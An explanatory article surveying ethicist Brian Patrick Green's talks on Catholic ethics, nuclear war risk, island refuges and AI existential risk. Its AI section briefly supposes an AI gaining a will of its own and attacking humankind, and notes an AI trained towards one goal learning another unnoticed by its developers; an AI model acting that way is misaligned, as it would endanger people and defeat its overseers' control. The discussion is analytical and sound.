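# Brian Patrick Green's talks on AI, existential risk and Catholic ethics

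## Who is Brian Patrick Green, and which of his talks are recorded?

Brian Patrick Green is an American ethicist who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. He teaches AI ethics and space ethics to graduate engineering students. According to *Brian Patrick Green*, a short biography from Fordham University, he also works with major technology companies, the World Economic Forum and the Partnership on AI, an association of AI companies and other organisations. He has contributed to three books with the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, which is responsible for schools, universities and cultural life.

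Green has spoken publicly since 2014 about human extinction, nuclear weapons, AI and Catholic ethics. His talks are interesting because he works among the people who build AI and has advised the Vatican on it. He trained in genetics and ethics, so the talks are not a good source on how AI systems work.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. People could survive but never recover that potential, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of death and damage on a world scale that humanity would probably survive, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left working societies elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term *existential risk*, and Green ended his 2014 talk by advertising Bostrom's upcoming visit to Santa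 Clara.

*Catholic social teaching* is the Church's body of teaching on society, work and the economy. Historians usually date it from 1891, when Pope Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution with *Rerum Novarum*. *Rerum Novarum* was an *encyclical*, a formal teaching letter from a pope. Kim Daniels, who directs Georgetown University's Initiative on Catholic Social Thought and Public Life, told KQED that encyclicals go out to all Catholics and to everyone of goodwill. Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* and released it in May 2026. Several of Green's most useful recordings respond to it.

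### From genetics to engineering ethics

Green tells his life story at greatest length in *Brian Green*, a Christians for Impact podcast interview about nuclear war. His father was an atheist and his mother a non-practising Catholic. A Jesuit school in San Francisco persuaded him that Christianity might not be completely irrational. At the University of California, Davis, where he spent time with evangelical Christians, he decided that it made more sense than the secular outlook he had grown up with. In the transcript that Comment published of a later interview, Mark Labberton, the Protestant host of the podcast *Conversing*, introduces Green as a man formed by the Catholic Church "for all of his life". Green's own account, in which he reasoned his way to belief at college, is the better guide.

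Green's path in science also had false starts. In *Voices of Santa Clara* (Cosgrave, 2018), a campus podcast interview, he recalls expecting to become a physicist until the advanced mathematics courses put him off. He moved to genetics, worked on genetic anthropology and plant biotechnology, and found that he disliked the laboratory. He told Christians for Impact that this discovery was close to devastating, because molecular biologists work in laboratories and he had no other plan.

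He and his wife married soon after graduating and joined Jesuit Volunteers International, which sent them to the Marshall Islands, a country of low coral atolls in the Pacific, from 2001 to 2003. Green taught high school there, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Brian Patrick Green*, and lived on Kwajalein Atoll, on the island where Marshallese workers from the neighboring American missile base live.

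The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, including its largest hydrogen bombs, which were about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Green says a tenth of the country is still uninhabitable. He explains that people can visit those islands but cannot safely eat what grows there, because two products of the fallout, strontium-90 and caesium-137, resemble elements the body needs. The body absorbs strontium in place of calcium and stores it in bone. It absorbs caesium in place of potassium, and the caesium leaves the body sooner. Both have half-lives of about thirty years, so by the 2023 interview, roughly two half-lives after the last test, about a quarter of the original material was left. Green told Labberton that almost all of his students had some family history with radiation or with the mechanised fighting of the Second World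 War.

The military still used the islands. One night Green watched parts of a Minuteman III, an American intercontinental missile, re-enter the atmosphere during a test. He saw what looked like three bright meteors, which were dummy warheads, and then a smaller, slower one, the vehicle that had held them together. He thought that if the warheads had been real, he would be dead. Years later he described the sight to a nuclear weapons designer, who said it must have been really cool. She answered "That's right" when he told her what he had thought that night.

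The sea also threatens the islands, which by Green's figures stand about six feet above the water on average and one or two feet above it at high tide. He calls the country the canary in the coal mine of technology ethics, because the bombs, the missiles and the warming climate all affected it early. His interviewer, who goes by JD, suggested that all of humanity is now in the islanders' position. The islands' example doesn't support a claim that broad, because losing them would be terrible and would end a nation, but it would meet neither of the two definitions of risk given above. Green draws a more modest lesson in the *Conversing* interview. He had been interested in technology for its own sake, and he came home more interested in what it does to people, some of whom never asked for it.

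Back in California, he enrolled at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. His master's thesis was on the Catholic Church's view of human genetic therapy and enhancement, and he told Cosgrave that his doctorate grew out of the question of what happens if people use technology to change human nature. He then applied for about fifty jobs, but no theology or philosophy department wanted him. Green blames academic fashion, because he drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who were out of favour, and worked on technology, which the departments did not consider their subject. Santa Clara's engineering school hired him part-time to teach engineering ethics, because its staff saw their students gaining a great deal of power and had nobody to help them think about it. This is Green's own account of the job market, but the job shaped his later work by teaching him to explain ethics to people who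 would soon have to ship products.

When he gave his 2014 talk, Green was assistant director of campus ethics at the Markkula Center. By 2018 he was its director of technology ethics, the center had joined the Partnership on AI, and he and his colleagues were training employees of Silicon Valley companies. He dates his serious work on AI to about 2016. In AI and Faith's *Brian Green / Vatican Conference on AI and the Common Good*, he says that AI was not an immediate concern during his graduate years, when he focused mostly on biotechnology. In his 2014 talk, however, he had already named AI among the technologies that might threaten civilisation. His books include *Space Ethics* (2021) and, with co-authors, *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies* (2023), a guide for companies that is better known as the ITEC handbook.

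### The recordings

The earliest talk, *Roman Catholicism and Transhumanism*, is also one of the best documented, with a video, a full transcript and the audience's questions. Transhumanism is the belief that people can use science and technology to go far beyond their present physical and mental limits. Green gave the talk in Piedmont, California, on 10 May 2014, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Religion and Transhumanism Conference 10 May 2014 in Piedmont CA* (2014). A page from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Green's university, also titled *Roman Catholicism and Transhumanism*, names the event as "Transhuman Visions". That can mislead, because Green opens by responding to things he had heard at the first Transhuman Visions conference that February.

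Green rejects claims by speakers there that Christians oppose longer lives because these would compete with heaven, and that Christians would never allow an immortal transhuman to die. He says Catholic institutions run about 26 per cent of the world's health-care facilities, but adds that the number comes from a Vatican council and may be biased. On genetics, he draws on his graduate research and reads Church documents since 1930 as readily accepting therapy and leaving enhancement open to debate, though under heavy suspicion. (Four years later, with Cosgrave, he said more bluntly that the Church opposes manipulation done only for enhancement.) He thinks the real disagreements concern the slim odds of physical immortality, the likelihood that the rich would get longer lives first, loose talk of human omnipotence, and what people may excuse in pursuit of a utopia. He then turns to extinction.

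Most of the recordings from the next decade are podcasts. In *AI, Ethics, and the Vatican*, Fernandez interviewed Green for her programme *SparkDialog* about the Vatican's meetings with technology companies and whether artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) is possible. The Beatrice Institute's *Can Tech Ethics Shape Our Future?* (2023) is a rerun of an older conversation. An excerpt in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can Tech Ethics Shape our Future?* shows his usual attitude, which is generally positive about technology but always mindful that something could go wrong. Human x Machine's *The Pope and AI?* (2025) and an undated episode of the Jesuit podcast *AMDG*, available on Anghami as *Faith, Ethics and Artificial Intelligence with Brian P. Green*, are both about the Church and AI. Podcast Addict's *Brian Green* (2023) gives the date and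 length of the Christians for Impact interview.

Three talks are less well documented. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Artificial Intelligence* includes one quotation from a panel at Union Theological Seminary in New York. Green's *Big Questions, and a Few Answers* gives a detailed abstract of a lecture at the Angelicum, a pontifical university in Rome. The University of Notre Dame's *Big Questions, and a Few Answers* announced a live stream of that lecture on YouTube, but this does not prove that a recording was kept. The Graduate Theological Union's *Russell Family Fellowship Public Forum* (2023) announces an online lecture titled "Should God Have Given Humans Technology?" but includes no video.

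The encyclical prompted several events in 2026. Green and four Santa Clara colleagues held a public panel 39 hours after its release, and Calande's *Are we building Babel or Jerusalem?* (2026) contains lightly edited highlights. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI and “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) lists a webinar on AI and consciousness for 29 July, and Raicu, in *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness?*, confirmed in August that the recording was available. She also warns that the webinar panel talked mainly about what AI does to human consciousness and only briefly discussed whether machines are conscious, near the end, when the philosopher Erick Ramirez summarised the arguments.

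The Council on Foreign Relations' webinar *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* is undated, but it took place in the second half of July. The moderator says that a fellow panellist attended an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war "this month", and that assembly ended on 16 July, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). The *Conversing* interview must date from a few months after the encyclical's release, since Labberton says it has been out that long.

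| Date | Host and format | Length | Main subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2014 | Religion and Transhumanism Conference, talk | Not stated | Catholicism, longer lives, genetic enhancement, extinction | Video and full transcript |
| 20 September 2018 (excerpt published) | *Voices of Santa Clara*, podcast interview | Not stated | Career, genetics, automation, space travel | Written excerpt; audio on the podcast's site |
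| 30 January 2020 | Union Theological Seminary, panel | Not stated | AI, ethics and religion | Description and one quotation |
| 1 June 2021 | *SparkDialog*, podcast interview | 42 min | AI ethics and the Vatican | Audio |
| February 2022 (announced) | Angelicum, online lecture | Not stated | AI and religion | Abstract and announcement |
| 14 June 2023 (rerun) | Beatrice Institute, podcast interview | 48 min | Technology ethics, from driverless cars to space colonies | Audio |
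| 30 August 2023 | Christians for Impact, podcast interview | 114 min | Preventing nuclear war | Audio and full machine transcript |
| 9 November 2023 (announced) | Graduate Theological Union, online lecture | Not stated | Whether God should have given humans technology | Announcement |
| Undated | *AMDG*, podcast interview | Not stated | Catholic approaches to AI | Audio |
| 13 June 2025 | Human x Machine, podcast interview | 51 min | The pope and AI | Audio |
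| 26 May 2026 | Santa Clara University, panel | Not stated | First response to *Magnifica Humanitas* | Written highlights and a short video reel |
| Second half of July 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations, webinar | Not stated | The encyclical, companies and nuclear risk | Video and full transcript |
| 29 July 2026 | Markkula Center, webinar | 1 hour (scheduled) | The encyclical and consciousness | Recording |
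| Mid-2026 | *Conversing* with Mark Labberton, podcast interview | Not stated | AI, war, human dignity and the encyclical | Full transcript |

Green has made other media appearances. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Articles on Artificial Intelligence* lists three episodes of a Radio Free Asia podcast and a video from the Diocese of San José, and the center's *AI* describes an interview for a PBS series.

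Most of the argument comes from the 2014 talk, the Christians for Impact interview, the Council on Foreign Relations webinar and *Conversing*, the only four items with full transcripts. Nobody has published a complete text from the years between 2014 and 2023, the period when Green took up AI seriously and began attending the Vatican's meetings. Anyone who wants to know how his views on AI formed has to listen to *SparkDialog*.

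The transcripts also contain errors. The Christians for Impact text turns Kwajalein into "Guadalin" and the Markkula Center into the "Marcos Center", which is harmless, but misattributed remarks are more serious. The 2014 transcript puts a questioner's suggestion that love of neighbour obliges Catholics to pursue life extension under Green's name. His actual, milder reply, that one could make that argument, follows in the same paragraph. The Council on Foreign Relations text attributes to Green a question about his own role that is plainly the moderator's. *Conversing* credits him with comparing the encyclical to "a kind of moral bath", which sounds much more like Labberton summing up.

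A newcomer should start with *Conversing*, a one-to-one conversation that covers topics from the Marshall Islands to the encyclical and includes Green's hopes for AI as well as his fears. The Christians for Impact interview is the natural second choice. It is long and AI is a side issue, but Green has time there to work through what preventing a catastrophe would involve.

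## Why does Green say Christians should work to prevent global catastrophe?

Green argues that people now have enough power to wreck the world, that they are sinful and make mistakes, and that Jesus told Christians to love their neighbours, who include people not yet born. Christians should therefore try to prevent catastrophes and prepare for the ones they fail to prevent. He makes this case most fully in the Christians for Impact interview, which came out in August 2023 but must have been recorded earlier. He treats the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a missile that landed in Poland as fresh news, and both happened in November 2022. He also complains that there hasn't been a big anti-nuclear film in a long time, though *Oppenheimer* had opened six weeks before the interview came out.

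### Sinful people with new powers

The claim about power goes back to the 2014 talk. Some transhumanists had suggested that humans could or should seek omnipotence. Green replied that the word can't apply to humans, because an omnipotent being would have to be the cause of its own existence, which nobody can become. He offered *anthropotence* instead, joining the Greek for "human" to the Latin for "power". A person's anthropotence is their share of everything humanity can do, so the average in 2014 was one seven-billionth, and a billionaire or a president had far more.

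Green also wanted the word to cover the power of the whole species, because the philosopher Hans Jonas had written about this power without naming it. Green was following Jonas's argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that technology has changed the nature and scope of human action, and that people who can now destroy humanity have a duty to keep it alive.

It doesn't work well as a measure, because shares always add up to one and so can't show Jonas's point that the total has grown. Green used the Kardashev scale for the total, which ranks civilisations by whether they control the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. But energy is a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory needs very little of it to make a deadly virus. Green doesn't use the word in the later interview, where his argument depends only on the fact that a few people can now kill hundreds of millions.

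He told Christians for Impact that Christians should find this fact especially worrying because they believe in sin. Once people have the capacity to destroy, somebody may use it on purpose or by accident. He compares the problem to safety engineering, where designers have to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Perfection is impossible, he says, but "better and worse are very real." An institution made up of sinful people can still catch some of their errors if a colleague questions a design or a regulator restrains a bad executive. He thinks people could have stepped in earlier at FTX.

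He also thinks non-Christians have shamed the churches by doing work that Christians should already have been doing. He calls effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, an amazing example and a critique of Christians.

### How likely is a nuclear war?

Green ranks nuclear war as the most pressing threat. He cites Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor and cryptographer who has worked on reducing nuclear arms. According to Green, Hellman put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, then raised it to about 1 per cent a month after Russia invaded Ukraine.

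If the chance of war in each period is *p*, the chance of at least one war within *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 per cent, this reaches one half after about 69 periods. That is about 69 years at the older rate of 1 per cent a year, or about five years and nine months at the wartime rate of 1 per cent a month.

Green's wartime figure is slightly lower than the original. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk to Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun, in which the world pulled the trigger about once every fifteen years before the invasion and about once a year during the war. One chance in six per year is roughly 1.5 per cent a month. Green also understates the odds of war that President Kennedy gave in 1962. He recalls them as between a quarter and a third, but Hellman, quoting Kennedy's speechwriter, gives them as "somewhere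 between one out of three and even". Kennedy's national security adviser put the odds at one in a hundred.

Hellman reached his peacetime figure of 1 per cent a year by ruling out 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the world should have had about six nuclear wars in the previous sixty years, and the chance of having none would be about one in four hundred. At 0.1 per cent, the world could expect to last a thousand years. Hellman thinks that is too hopeful, because he expects ten to twenty crises like the Cuban one in that time and puts the chance of full-scale war in each at more than 10 per cent. His argument against the higher figure is fairly solid, but his argument against the lower one depends on his reading of the 1962 crisis. Even if that reading is right, the argument is inconclusive, because at exactly 10 per cent a crisis the world would still get through ten of them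 about a third of the time.

Other forecasters were much less alarmed. *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022* (Sempere and Yagudin, 2022) reports a forecasting group's estimates from the same month as Hellman's report. The group gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year and, if Russia did, a 9.6 per cent chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine. It put the chance of both at 1.6 per cent.

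| Estimate | Chance per year | Time to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, before the invasion | 1% | 69 years |
| Hellman's wartime figure as Green gives it | 11.4% | 5 years 9 months |
| Hellman's own wartime figure | 16.7% | 3 years 10 months |
| Sempere and Yagudin, conflict spreading beyond Ukraine | 1.6% | 43 years |

The last column assumes that the risk never changes. If it instead starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance that a war *ever* happens is only about 18 per cent. This is the best argument for Green's "better and worse", because steady improvement can keep the total risk low even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. We can't tell from the years since the interview who was right, because even at 1 per cent a month, the world had about a 62 per cent chance of getting through the next four years without a nuclear war.

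Green calls a large nuclear war a global catastrophic risk, but not necessarily an extinction risk. He expects the blasts and the fallout on crops to kill a double-digit percentage of humanity, with the northern hemisphere hit hardest.

### Why deterrence can fail

His interviewer, JD, asks whether *mutually assured destruction* is enough to prevent this. Under that doctrine, neither side attacks because each knows the other would destroy it in return. Green answers that the threat works only on an enemy who can be identified and who thinks in a certain way. During the Cold War, a missile fired at one side from a submarine almost certainly came from the other side. If North Korea gets missile submarines too, the victim may not know whom to punish. The threat also can't prevent accidents, or deter a leader who believes that some good will come of a suicidal attack. Green says his book *Space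 Ethics* lists ten ways deterrence can fail.

Green trusts American nuclear controls more than most, because the weapons need codes to work and the rules require two people to take part. But the two-person rule covers the crews who handle and fire the weapons, while the president alone can order a launch, so it is a weak check on a reckless president. Green trusts Russia's controls much less because its army performed so badly in Ukraine. That is weak evidence, since a separate branch of the Russian military looks after the warheads.

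Some of Green's examples show deterrence working. He has no doubt that Russia would have left Ukraine alone if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up, and he points out that the United States invaded Iraq but won't invade North Korea. His position makes sense only if deterrence usually works and a single failure is intolerable. That view also explains why he admires the Catholic Church's call to abolish nuclear weapons but sees no clear way to achieve it. He says the world would become more dangerous if only one side disarmed. He doesn't condemn the devout Christians he knows who designed nuclear weapons to protect the West from communism.

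In the long run, Green wants countries to stop being enemies. Americans don't worry about British or French warheads, and a war between Germany and France, which fought each other in the 1940s, is now unimaginable. He credits democracy for much of that, and he cites Pope John XXIII's 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris* for the idea that disarmament has to reach people's souls. He admits that showing affection to Vladimir Putin won't be enough. But Franco-German friendship took decades to build, which might be fast enough if the world has 69 years and is far too slow if it has 69 months.

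### Slower weapons and island refuges

Green wants people to reduce the danger and prepare for what remains. His motto is that technology should "make good easier and make evil harder". Weapons designers usually do the opposite, because they consider a bomb better if it kills more people faster. Green wants the nuclear powers to agree on smaller weapons, so that a mistake kills fewer people, and on slower ones, perhaps with no ballistic missiles, so that leaders have time to think. The missile that landed in Poland was small, and governments could take their time to find out whose it was, but a president who believes a massive attack will land in five minutes can't wait to investigate.

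Warheads have already shrunk, though by less than Green suggests. He says megaton weapons were about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That is right for a fifteen-megaton weapon, but a one-megaton weapon is about 67 times as powerful. Green doesn't discuss two weaknesses in the proposal. A slow weapon gives extra time only if the other side can see it coming, and a low-flying cruise missile is harder to spot than a ballistic one. A leader may also be more willing to use a small nuclear weapon.

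In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green discuss preparing for catastrophe by setting up island refuges. They describe adaptation as "plan B" after prevention, and argue that even a one per cent gain in the chance of survival is worth considering. They note that New Caledonia and American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza by quarantine and had no deaths from it. Their ideal refuge is thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, has between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, grows its own food, and has a mountain at least a kilometre high in case of tsunamis. Only a few of the world's roughly one million islands qualify, and the Marshallese atolls where Green once taught are too low to be among them.

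A refuge like that might save the species but little else. Green concedes in the Christians for Impact interview that people on the smallest islands would return to the Stone Age and might be trapped there forever. If *nobody* ever recovered, that would be an existential catastrophe even with survivors. So Green has to show not only that some people would live through a nuclear war, but also that they could rebuild.

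Larger islands are better suited to that. Green thinks Australia could run an industrial civilisation by itself and that New Zealand would struggle to. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores countries from 0 to 1 on how well they could preserve a technological society through a pandemic, and ranks Australia (0.71) ahead of New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). It adds that preparations in Australia and New Zealand might also help against a nuclear winter.

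By Green's logic, adaptation such as building refuges can make a war more likely because it weakens deterrence. He explains that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty existed to stop either side from "picking up shields". If two people stand with swords raised and one reaches for a shield, the balance between them is gone. He thinks the United States avoided building fallout shelters everywhere for the same reason. Shelters in California would have this problem, but refuges in New Zealand largely avoid it because they don't protect either side.

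### Would God prevent it?

JD then raises two religious objections. One is that God promised Noah after the flood that he would protect the earth, so Christians can leave the distant future to him. Green says that whenever he hears this, he thinks of the people who died in genocides and "really would have wished that God had stepped in". In his view, God gave people freedom, and they can do terrible things with it. Green allows that God may already have intervened, perhaps during the Cuban crisis, when the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo. Nobody can show that God wasn't involved in that decision. But Green doesn't want to rely on God to prevent something that people could prevent themselves. He doesn't think this shows a lack of faith in God, and he sees human freedom as a sign of God's faith in people.

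Even if God permits genocides but would never permit the end of the human race, he might still permit a nuclear war, which Green expects humanity to survive. History gives no reason to think that God rules out killing on a vast scale.

The other objection is that the end times are near. JD cites a 2010 Pew survey in which about 40 per cent of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050. Green answers that nobody knows when Jesus will return, that two thousand years have passed, and that the wait might be another two years or another two thousand. He sees no reason why a nuclear war should coincide with the Second Coming. He says Christians should prepare to die and be judged, help their neighbours, and take responsibility for the technology humans have made.

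Freedom explains why people misuse dangerous technology, but not why God made a universe in which such technology is possible. Green took up that problem in November 2023 in an online lecture, "Should God Have Given Humans Technology?", which the Graduate Theological Union announced as a discussion of nuclear weapons, space technologies, synthetic biology and AI. CTNS, the centre that hosted him, has no recording of the lecture on its fellowship page, *The Russell Family Research Fellowship in Religion and Science*. The paper he gave at a research conference the next day became an article, *Emerging Technologies as Provocations for Theology and Ethics* (2026). In its abstract, Green asks why God's universe holds latent technologies that "could kill us all".

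### Neighbours in time

Green bases the positive half of his argument on the commandment to love one's neighbour. He says that someone who should love one or two neighbours should also love two million or two billion, and that neighbours can be distant in time as well as in space. People honour past neighbours by telling the truth about them and valuing what they handed down. People also owe future neighbours the best world they can pass on, including its knowledge and culture. Green adds that a century isn't so far away, because some of today's babies will live to see the end of it.

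JD asks whether the number of future people means that even a tiny risk should weigh heavily. Green generally agrees about the future but won't do the calculation. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, have to decide whether to apply a *discount rate*, which makes later harms count for less. At 1 per cent a year, a death a century from now counts for 37 per cent of a death today, and a death a thousand years from now for about one part in 21,000. With no discount, the future outweighs everything else. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) imagines a population of ten billion people, living hundred-year lives, that lasts another billion years. On the utilitarian view, raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a billion lives for certain.

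Green thinks utilitarianism fails here and turns to *virtue ethics*, which asks what a good person would do. A good person doesn't ruin the world for the next generation, so people can know that ruining it is wrong without using a discount rate.

That is a good answer to the question of whether to ruin the world, but few people who work on these risks face that question. Suppose a government can pay either for a warning system that would cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, or for vaccines that would save a hundred thousand children. A good person could choose either, and neither choice ruins the future. Green tells JD that the hard decisions are between two good things. Asked how a virtue ethicist makes them, he points to moral exemplars: Jesus, the saints, and Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield crops prevented famines. But Borlaug spent his career feeding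 people who were already alive, so if his example favours either option, it favours the vaccines.

Green advises students to look for work where their talents, their interests and the world's needs meet, so some will work on nuclear risk and others on hunger. That may be enough for a student choosing a job, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend on each problem.

### How much caution is enough?

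In 2014 Green proposed a much stricter rule. Engineers define risk as harm multiplied by probability, and Green argued that if the harm is unacceptable, as extinction is, any probability above zero is too high, so people should not take the action. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid almost any powerful technology. It also conflicts with the interview, where he says that engineers who insisted on guarding against asteroid strikes could never build anything. He wasn't sure of the rule even in 2014, and asked his audience what number they would put on extinction if they had to.

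The same talk contains a warning that counts against the rule. Green said that utopia is an infinite good, so it can seem to justify any finite evil and makes the present look worthless and expendable. He had the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century in mind. In a later interview, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Religious Transhumanism 12*, he gives the example of the unselfish "communist man", who was promised and never appeared. But the same reasoning applies to an infinite evil, since someone who believes that extinction is infinitely bad can excuse anything that makes it slightly less likely.

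Green partly recognized this when he warned that if one group regards a project as utopia and another regards it as extinction, the two will have no way to settle the dispute. He admitted that Christians have the same trouble with heaven, but said that St Paul resolves it in Romans 3:8, which forbids doing evil so that good may come. That verse rules out murder and lies as ways to save the world, but it doesn't limit honest spending.

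Riedener tries to define the duty more precisely. He works from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whom Green also draws on, and considers only cases in which humans cause their own extinction and leave no other intelligence behind. He gives three reasons why such an extinction would be a moral disaster. Humanity would have permanently failed to fulfill the purpose God gave it, which includes having descendants. It would have committed the sin of pride, by trusting itself with powers it couldn't control and so making a decision over life and death that belongs to God. And it would have destroyed the most valuable part of creation, the only physical creatures made in God's image.

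He also addresses the point about providence that Green leaves open. Christians still check their brakes even though they believe that God governs what happens on the roads. God promised Noah only that a *flood* would never again destroy all life, and the Bible describes a violent end far more often than it promises a long future.

Riedener answers the question of priorities by arguing that reducing these risks is a matter of *due care* rather than charity. A driver who speeds through a crossing to reach a meeting on time does wrong even if he hits nobody, because he owes the pedestrians due care. Humanity owes the same care about its own survival. Because this is a duty not to do harm, it doesn't weaken with distance in time, and nobody can fulfil it by giving generously to the poor. Riedener accepts that it may leave considerably less money for ordinary charity.

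That is more than Green offers, but it still doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention. The driver has to check the brakes but doesn't have to stay at home, and somebody must decide how much checking is enough. Riedener says the answer depends on how the good that people hope for compares with the harm they risk, and on whether they could get the same good more safely. He adds that a modern reader would interpret this through expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, the kind of calculation Green had hoped to avoid.

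The duty also falls on humanity as a whole. A government that builds a missile owes due care, but a parish that has never built one looks much more like it is giving to charity when it considers funding arms-control research. Riedener's argument covers extinction, which Green doesn't expect from a nuclear war. The commandment to love one's neighbour is a better argument for preventing a war that kills two billion people and leaves six billion alive.

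## Does Green treat AI as an existential risk, and which harms does he stress?

Green counts AI among the existential risks, but he worries much more about what governments, armies and companies will do with it than about an AI that turns on humanity. Most of the harms he talks about are smaller than extinction, and several have already begun.

Green addresses the subject most directly in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He writes that he cares about AI existential safety because "human life, culture, and civilization are worth protecting". In his view, power lets people act, intelligence helps them identify which actions might be desirable, and ethics helps them see which of those are good. The statement is undated, but he probably wrote it by 2022, because he mentions working with the Pontifical Council for Culture,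 which the Vatican merged into a larger office that year.

Green says he works on the problem in four ways. He does some direct work on AI risk and safety, which he doesn't describe further. He trains the people who build AI, and the people who teach them, to use practical ethical tools. He works on refuges, on and off the Earth. He also helps cultural institutions such as the Vatican learn about AI's dangers and opportunities. An island refuge could shelter people from a virus designed with AI, but probably not from an AI that was trying to kill everyone.

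### People as the main danger

In TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, an article for business readers, Green separates the risks of AI itself from the risks of people using it. AI itself might make simple errors in computation or, at the other extreme, gain a will of its own and attack humankind, though he saw no clear way for that to happen at the time. People might use AI to put nuclear weapons on a hair trigger, make deadlier biological weapons, spread disinformation or control a population. He thinks there are "vastly more chances" of people using AI for existentially risky purposes than of AI pursuing them by itself. TechTarget revised the article in 2026, but his remarks are undated and may be several years old.

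He also told TechTarget that one existential risk from AI is "100% real", referring to AI-generated content that holds people's attention and blinds them to important issues, and to marketing that lures them into buying things that are bad for them. Both are certainly happening, but neither is itself existential. At most, a distracted public might fail to notice another risk that could be existential.

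The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI Existential Risk*, a short notice about the article, says that "doomerism" ignores the genuine threats AI poses now, but this is the center's interpretation. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, Green himself called the word "a group signifier" and said that effective accelerationists, who want people to build AI as fast as possible, use it against anyone who worries about the risks.

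Green puts human survival first among five values in *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future* (2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute. The others are sustainability, sociality, education and truth-seeking, and he traces all five to Thomas Aquinas. He thinks non-believers should accept them too, because reasoning depends on life, society and truth, so anyone who denies these values undermines reason itself. The proof is weaker than he suggests, because a person must be alive to argue that humanity should die out but can do so without contradiction, just as someone can argue in English that English should die out.

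In the same essay Green wants people to use AI to reduce the risk of extinction, monitor unsustainable activities and restrain the worst antisocial behaviour. He doesn't know whether faster or slower AI development would be safer. He says small groups of people are running this experiment, "notably without a control group". The Catholic Church had no direct position on speed when he wrote, but he thought its teaching that it must protect mankind from self-destruction firmly favoured caution. Green doesn't go on to argue for slower development, though that caution ought to count in its favour, since people can speed up later but can't reverse an extinction.

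### Could a machine replace us?

The Beatrice Institute lists artificial general intelligence among the topics of its interview with Green, and in the published excerpts he discusses what such a machine would mean for how people see themselves. If people can put everything special about humanity into an outside object, and the object is better at it, he asks, "What's good about us anymore?" He answers that God commands people to love God and their neighbours, and that love, compassion and caring will still make people different however much they hand over to machines.

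He adds that people can recognise what a tool is for, although its purpose exists in their minds, not in the tool. This ability also lets them ask what their own lives are for, which he connects with religious thought.

He expressed a similar hope in January 2020, when he told a panel at Union Theological Seminary that AI might show people they should spend more time helping each other. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics also quoted him as fearing that AI might turn people into "cogs in a giant machine", which he said the economic system wanted anyway.

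This may comfort someone who fears that machines will make people worthless, but not someone who fears that machines will be dangerous, because a machine that can do everything a person can except love gives them more reason to worry.

Green gives no probability of extinction from AI in *Conversing*, in his remarks to TechTarget or in the 2024 essay. Nor does he explain in any technical detail how people might lose control of an AI system. He would have to discuss how a system trained towards one goal might learn another, and whether its developers would notice. The odds he quotes to Christians for Impact are for nuclear war. The *SparkDialog* and Beatrice Institute recordings may contain more on AI.

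### Turning people into data

Green planned to discuss AI and religion under four headings in his online lecture for the Angelicum, which Notre Dame listed for 16 February 2022. This is what Green promised in the abstract:

- **Ethical:** bias, safety, transparency, privacy, jobs, inequality and "moral de-skilling", which means that people get worse at moral judgement. He thought secular thinkers already covered much of this ground.
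- **Anthropological:** what makes humans unique if machines can have and improve on their intelligence, and what it means to have a body and a limited life.
- **Theological:** movements that treat AI as a potential god, believe that an AI runs the universe as a simulation, or hope to build heaven with technology. He also thought AI could help people express the image of God in themselves.
- **Political:** AI might relieve scarcity and inefficiency, or give a totalitarian government the means to watch everyone and to promote or suppress religion.

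Extinction isn't on the list, although "safety" could include it.

Four years later he brought many of these worries together under one idea, the *technocratic paradigm*, Pope Francis's name for a worldview that treats people and nature as raw material for technology to manage. In the interview that Comment published, Green reads a passage from a book he co-wrote, which says that the paradigm reduces a person to someone who manipulates the material conditions of life, and the world, including other people, to something to manipulate.

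Green says someone who thinks this way sees a forest as board feet of lumber and a beautiful stone as ore. He finds the same habit on both sides of the immigration debate. Some people want immigrants because they will pick crops, and others think everything will be fine once so many million have left. Neither side thinks of immigrants as people with stories and relationships. He also applies the idea to the Marshall Islands, which the United States saw as a place remote enough to test its biggest bombs.

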